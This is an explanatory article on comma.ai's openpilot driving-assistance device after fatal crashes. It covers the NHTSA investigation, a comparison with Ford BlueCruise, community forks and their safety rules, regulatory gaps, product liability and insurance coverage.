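Ford's BlueCruise is a better comparison than the national average, because NHTSA has been investigating a similar failure in that system for longer. The agency began its investigation in April 2024 after two fatal crashes at night. The NTSB found that in both crashes, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in partial automation mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. In San Antonio, the car hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, it hit two vehicles stopped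 in the left lane of Interstate 95.

NHTSA followed its preliminary work with a further probe. Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* reports that one issue was the potential for "false detection of stationary objects at longer distances". False detections are connected to failures to detect stopped cars. A system that brakes for every uncertain detection far ahead will sometimes brake for nothing, but waiting for more certainty delays braking for a real car. comma.ai's engineers face the same trade-off.

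Ford's BlueCruise works only on mapped highways and, like openpilot, watches the driver with a camera. Each system has come first in a Consumer Reports ranking. Ford vehicles using BlueCruise have still been in fatal collisions with stationary vehicles, so such crashes are not limited to aftermarket devices. The NTSB has called for standard performance requirements for driver monitoring. It wants systems to add up repeated short distractions and to distinguish a glance at the road from a glance at a phone held in the same direction.

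The comparison does not rule out that openpilot was at fault. The NTSB established that BlueCruise was operating in both of its cases, but NHTSA has not yet publicly established that openpilot was operating in each of the comma crashes. Ford also builds the car, the software and the emergency braking, so investigators can ask one company about all three.

### Since September

When IT之家 summarised TechCrunch's report on 27 September, neither comma.ai nor Hotz, who stepped back from daily management in 2022, had answered TechCrunch's request for comment. The company published nothing on its blog between 16 September and 23 October, when it announced openpilot 0.11.2. After that release, the hands-free slogan that NHTSA had quoted was still at the top of comma.ai's home page. New versions also complicate the investigation a little, because most cars' software becomes less like that in the crashed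 cars as owners update, and investigators have to establish which version each crashed car was running.

The case does not appear to have moved to an engineering analysis. On 2 December, NHTSA's list of investigations showed ten cases opened between 23 October and 19 November, none of them an engineering analysis of comma.ai. That is unsurprising after ten weeks, given how long the BlueCruise case has taken.

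Even if the investigation is thorough, the public may see little of the evidence. Land Line, an American trucking magazine, found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for one Tesla case were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Anyone can inspect openpilot's code, but people would need the recordings from the five cars to tell whether it was driving.

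## Modified versions, liability and insurance

A comma four arrives without any driving software. The buyer can install either openpilot or a fork, which is a version that someone other than comma.ai has modified and distributes. comma.ai's sales page, *comma four*, describes the device as compatible with openpilot and "a wide variety of community forks". Identical cars with identical devices may therefore drive differently, and after a crash investigators have to find out which software was running before they can assess whether it was at fault.

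### What forks change

Most forks exist because owners want something that comma.ai has left out. In a January 2026 discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one owner praised the fork sunnypilot for letting him work the accelerator and brake himself while the software keeps steering. Sunnypilot can also read the car's blind-spot sensors and change lanes without waiting for the driver to nudge the wheel. Some forks are written for a single car model. An owner on the Chevy Bolt EV Forum described driving 8,000 to 9,000 miles in a year with a comma 3X and using three forks, including FrogPilot and one written for the Bolt. Apilot, a Korean fork, slows the car for speed cameras and bends.

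These are mostly conveniences, but they can affect safety. For example, a driver who no longer has to nudge the wheel to start a lane change has one less reason to look first.

comma.ai encourages a good deal of this. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* it invited developers to "mess with models, UI, tuning, controls, device hardware, or sensors", provided that they left the driver monitoring and the panda's safety code alone. Neither safeguard helps the software notice a stopped car, so a developer could replace the driving model with one that is worse at recognising stationary vehicles and still comply with every rule.

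### comma.ai's rules and how far they reach

Under the current rules, set out in *Safety*, a fork must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks against excessive actuation. Developers may now change the safety code itself, but a fork that does so may not use the openpilot trademark. It must also keep the full safety test suite and pass every test, including new ones that cover its changes. comma.ai bans violators and their users from its servers.

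sunnypilot has adopted the policy. In sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, its developers promise that all official versions follow comma.ai's rules and warn that anyone who breaks them will lose access to sunnypilot's channels too. Their list forbids any change that stops the brake pedal from cancelling the software's control of speed. It doesn't mention steering, which fits the feature that the Hacker News user liked. A driver can still turn the wheel against openpilot's limited torque, so separate steering need not break comma.ai's rules. But with a fork that works this way, a record of the driver braking doesn't prove that the software had stopped steering.

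Apilot is an openpilot fork whose readme dates from the comma three era. In it, the developers tell users that comma.ai has put the fork on a list of bad or unsafe ones, probably because of changes to the driver monitoring and various convenience options. They warn that a device that uploads data will be banned, say that users are responsible for any accident, and recommend the official version to anyone in doubt. This is unusually candid, but it also means that some owners weaken a safeguard after reading a warning about it.

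The ban is a weak deterrent for such owners because the driving software runs on the device. comma.ai says a comma four needs no app, subscription or account. A banned owner loses online services such as stored video, but the software can still steer the car.

The ban may make crashes harder to trace. Once comma.ai bans a device whose software it considers unsafe, it no longer receives uploads that might have alerted it to a crash. A recording of the crash may then exist only on the device, which in the case of the comma four stores about ten hours of footage.

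Critics can fairly say that comma.ai sells hardware on which anyone can run unsafe code, and uses the range of forks as a selling point. The fine print on the sales page covers returns, repairs and windshield mounting, but not the fork rules. The defence is that the code is open to inspection, the rules are public, and the driver chose the software. Inspection helps when someone examines the exact version in the car, though few owners could do that themselves. The argument from choice is weaker, because other road users didn't choose the software and neither, presumably, did the two passengers who died in the back of the RAV4 in Louisiana.

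### What FrogPilot changed and what it inherited

IT之家 identifies the fork in that RAV4 as FrogPilot, but the name alone does little to explain the crash because no published account establishes which version was installed, whether it differed from openpilot in any way that mattered, or whether it weakened any safeguard.

A fork starts as a copy of openpilot and usually keeps most of it. 汽车商业评论 concludes that a fault in something the fork added points to the fork's developer as responsible, while a fault in the inherited driving model, planning code or safety code points to comma.ai. Both parts may also work as intended but fail in combination. For example, a fork might change the following distance in a way that leaves the inherited braking code too little room.

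Openpilot itself has trouble with stopped vehicles, so the fork in the Louisiana case may have inherited that weakness. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but only a hypothesis. If the recording survived, investigators could test it, because openpilot can run on recorded data on an ordinary computer. They could run the video through both the fork and the openpilot version it came from, and compare when each detected the police car. If both missed it, the fork's changes would matter less. The comparison becomes unreliable from the moment the two versions would have driven differently, because the recording shows only what one of them did.

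### The regulatory gap

Jalopnik's *Aftermarket Self-Driving Systems Are A Menace To Your Safety* argues that products like comma.ai's fall into a regulatory gap. NHTSA told Jalopnik that they come under its "defect authority" and that companies must recall equipment that poses an unreasonable risk. But the federal rule against making a car's safety equipment inoperative does not apply to individuals, so an owner can make a change at home that a repair shop could not legally make.

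The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars, told Jalopnik it had no plans to evaluate aftermarket systems that take active control. SEMA, the trade association for car accessories, knew of no industry guidelines for validating the safety of such systems. The questions Jalopnik emailed to comma.ai's support address bounced, so the article contains no reply from the company.

In its BlueCruise investigation, the NTSB found a general lack of federal performance standards for Level 2 systems. As a result, Ford drivers can switch off automatic emergency braking while using hands-free BlueCruise, and can set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit. Much of this gap in standards is common to factory and aftermarket systems, so Jalopnik is too generous to carmakers when it contrasts openpilot with their systems, which it describes as tested against a litany of standards.

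Forks are harder to recall because someone has to carry out the recall. comma.ai can send a correction over the internet to devices running openpilot, but a device running a fork presumably gets its updates from the fork's developer, who may be a volunteer in another country. comma.ai could restrict its hardware to approved software, and 汽车商业评论 describes tighter control of versions as one option for the company. Doing so would reduce the openness that attracted its developers.

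### Who can be held responsible

No court is publicly known to have decided who pays when a car running openpilot crashes. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a May 2026 overview by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the United States has no federal liability statute for automated driving. State law decides liability, mostly through negligence and product-liability claims. In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that someone owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. A product-liability claim may allege that the product had a defective design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning.

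The driver is the easiest party to sue because the driver is responsible for supervising a Level 2 system. A driver who falls asleep at 80 mph clearly breaches that duty. Installing a fork could also count against the driver, especially if the fork's developers had warned that comma.ai considered it unsafe.

But a driver's carelessness doesn't clear everyone else of liability. In 2025 a Florida jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal 2019 crash with Autopilot engaged. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, and the jury assigned him two-thirds of the blame. Tesla's third of the compensatory damages came to about $43 million, and the other $200 million was punitive damages. The Next Web's *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (2026) describes a newer suit that relies on the same argument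 and names both the driver and Tesla.

Data from the car can change the account of what happened in such cases. In the Texas crash, the driver had pressed the accelerator fully and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Whether the driver was pressing the accelerator could also decide a case about openpilot, which cannot brake while the pedal is pressed.

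Other cases may end differently from the one in Florida. Tesla won two California trials in 2023 and has settled several other cases confidentially, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Sued After Woman Killed by Car Crashing into Her House* (2026).

#### comma.ai

Comma.ai's exposure to product liability depends first on whether openpilot is a product. Lawyers interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?* in late 2016 disagreed. Lawrence Rosen, who specialises in open-source software, said it was not. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation compared code to published instructions, which the US Constitution generally protects as speech. Larry Coben, a product-liability lawyer, said he didn't know. Heather Meeker, a software lawyer, pointed out that someone can be liable even for things they give away, such as light bulbs that explode.

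The facts are now less favorable to comma.ai. Walsh's argument rested partly on the extra steps needed to combine the code with hardware, which were considerable in 2016. comma.ai now sells the hardware, cable and mount together and promises a 15-minute installation. It still ships the device without driving software, and notes in the fine print that the comma four comes with nothing "capable of controlling a car", but higher on the same page it tells buyers that the device "runs openpilot". A court might well treat the package as one product, though none has yet had to decide.

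If it did, the warnings would become central. comma.ai's warning about stationary vehicles, repeated on its support page, *comma support*, is a good defence to a claim that it failed to warn. It helps less against a claim of defective design, because it shows that comma.ai knew about the weakness and sold the device anyway. The plaintiff would usually need to show that a safer design was feasible, and the emergency braking that comma.ai lists as a longer-term goal would be an obvious candidate.

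A company's marketing can undercut its warnings. Before the Florida trial, the judge refused to dismiss the case and wrote that a reasonable jury could find "reckless disregard" by Tesla. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) describes a 2016 Tesla video whose caption claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". comma.ai's claims are milder. It says on its sales page that openpilot can drive for hours "with the help of an attentive driver", which acknowledges the driver's role. It also says there that Consumer Reports "rated us as the top driver assistance system", without adding that the rating dates from 2020 and was for the comma two. A plaintiff who had relied on that statement could cite it in court.

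The disclaimers give comma.ai only limited protection. Meeker told IEEE Spectrum that a company cannot contract out of product liability for personal injury. Michael Overly, another lawyer, said that a licence binds only the people who accept it, so anyone else who is injured could still sue for negligence. For fuller protection, he said, Hotz would need users to promise to cover any damages. A later version of openpilot's readme, which Apilot reproduces, requires users to indemnify comma.ai against claims, judgments and legal fees arising from their use of the software.

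Suppose a cyclist hit by a car running openpilot wins $1 million from comma.ai. If a court enforces the indemnity clause, comma.ai can demand the $1 million and its legal costs from the car's owner. The cyclist would still be entitled to the money from comma.ai. Few owners could pay that much, and a court might refuse to enforce such a broad term against a consumer, so the clause is probably more useful to comma.ai as a deterrent than as a way to recover money.

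#### The fork's author and the carmaker

A fork's author faces similar negligence claims over their own code. The defence that free code is speech is stronger for someone who sells no hardware. The indemnity clause that Apilot reproduces covers comma.ai, its staff and its customers, but it does not name fork developers. Many fork authors may avoid being sued because they are hard to find or have little money, which gives an injured person a reason to pursue comma.ai even when the fork seems to be at fault.

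The carmaker can argue that it neither sold nor approved the device. That defense is strong if openpilot was in control, but weaker if the stock cruise control was setting the speed or the carmaker's emergency braking failed. comma.ai reassures buyers that federal law stops a company from voiding a warranty merely because the owner installed an aftermarket part. A carmaker can still refuse to repair damage the part caused, and warranty law doesn't determine who pays an injured person.

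The Missouri crash, in which the driver of a Honda Accord had reportedly fallen asleep, could raise all of these questions. The crash has led to a lawsuit, but published accounts do not identify the parties, the court or the claims. Honda has cited papers from the case, but this does not show that it is a defendant, since a carmaker can obtain such papers without being sued.

A claim against the driver would be straightforward if he was asleep. A claim against comma.ai would probably depend on driver monitoring. Comma.ai's support page says that the system "alerts the driver when distracted or asleep", and further down that it is not an exact measure of alertness. A jury would have to decide which statement a buyer was entitled to rely on. One Hacker News user expected even more, believing that a comma device would pull over if the driver fell asleep, but comma.ai has described only slowing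 the car. A claim against Honda would need evidence that Honda's own equipment was controlling the speed or should have braked.

### Insurance

comma.ai tells owners to contact their insurer, because coverage is a matter between the two of them. It adds that "we have not heard of any providers rejecting coverage to comma hardware users", and links to a Reddit discussion that a Hacker News user described as seven years old. Jalopnik found Reddit users who told a different story, of denied claims and, in one case, an insurer that refused to cover the driver any longer. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither includes the wording of a policy.

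Both could also be true, because an insurer may sell a policy to someone who never mentions the device and object only after a crash. comma.ai's statement is about insurers turning customers away, which is less worrying for an owner who already has a policy than an objection after a crash.

Online posts leave it unclear whether insurers would pay claims for cars fitted with comma devices. On ClubLexus, one user with 10,000 miles on a device assured readers "insurance will not deny your claim for this", and another asked whether he had ever had an accident that tested this. A British commenter on Hacker News worried about undeclared modifications and thought an insurer would still compensate other people but pay the driver nothing.

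The second half of that is too pessimistic as a general rule. Under Britain's Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, an insurer can refuse the whole claim if the customer deliberately or recklessly gave a false answer. If the customer was merely careless, and the insurer would have covered the car at a higher price, it can reduce the payment in proportion:

payment = claim × (premium charged / premium it would have charged)

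An owner who paid £500 when the correct premium was £625 would receive 80 percent of the claim. If the insurer would not have covered the car at any price, it can refuse the claim but must normally return the premium. American rules vary by state. Nearly all states require drivers to carry some liability cover, according to Progressive's *Insurance for self-driving cars*, but the legal minimum is often far below the cost of a serious injury.

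comma.ai also says that insurers are "beginning to understand the safety benefits" of systems like openpilot, without naming one. Tesla does reward drivers for using its own system, through its own insurance business. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* sets out a score in which every mile with the system engaged counts as a perfect 100. A driver who otherwise scores 80 and uses the system for half of all miles gets 90, and a higher score means a lower premium. This is a pricing decision by a company that wants people to use its software, so it is poor evidence that the software is safer. It also depends on Tesla knowing which software each car runs and when, which an ordinary insurer cannot know about a car with a comma device unless the owner tells it.

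No insurer's written position on openpilot has surfaced in these disputes. An owner who wants to be sure of coverage needs to name the fork and get the answer in writing, because an insurer that has agreed to cover a car with openpilot may not have agreed to cover one with modified software.
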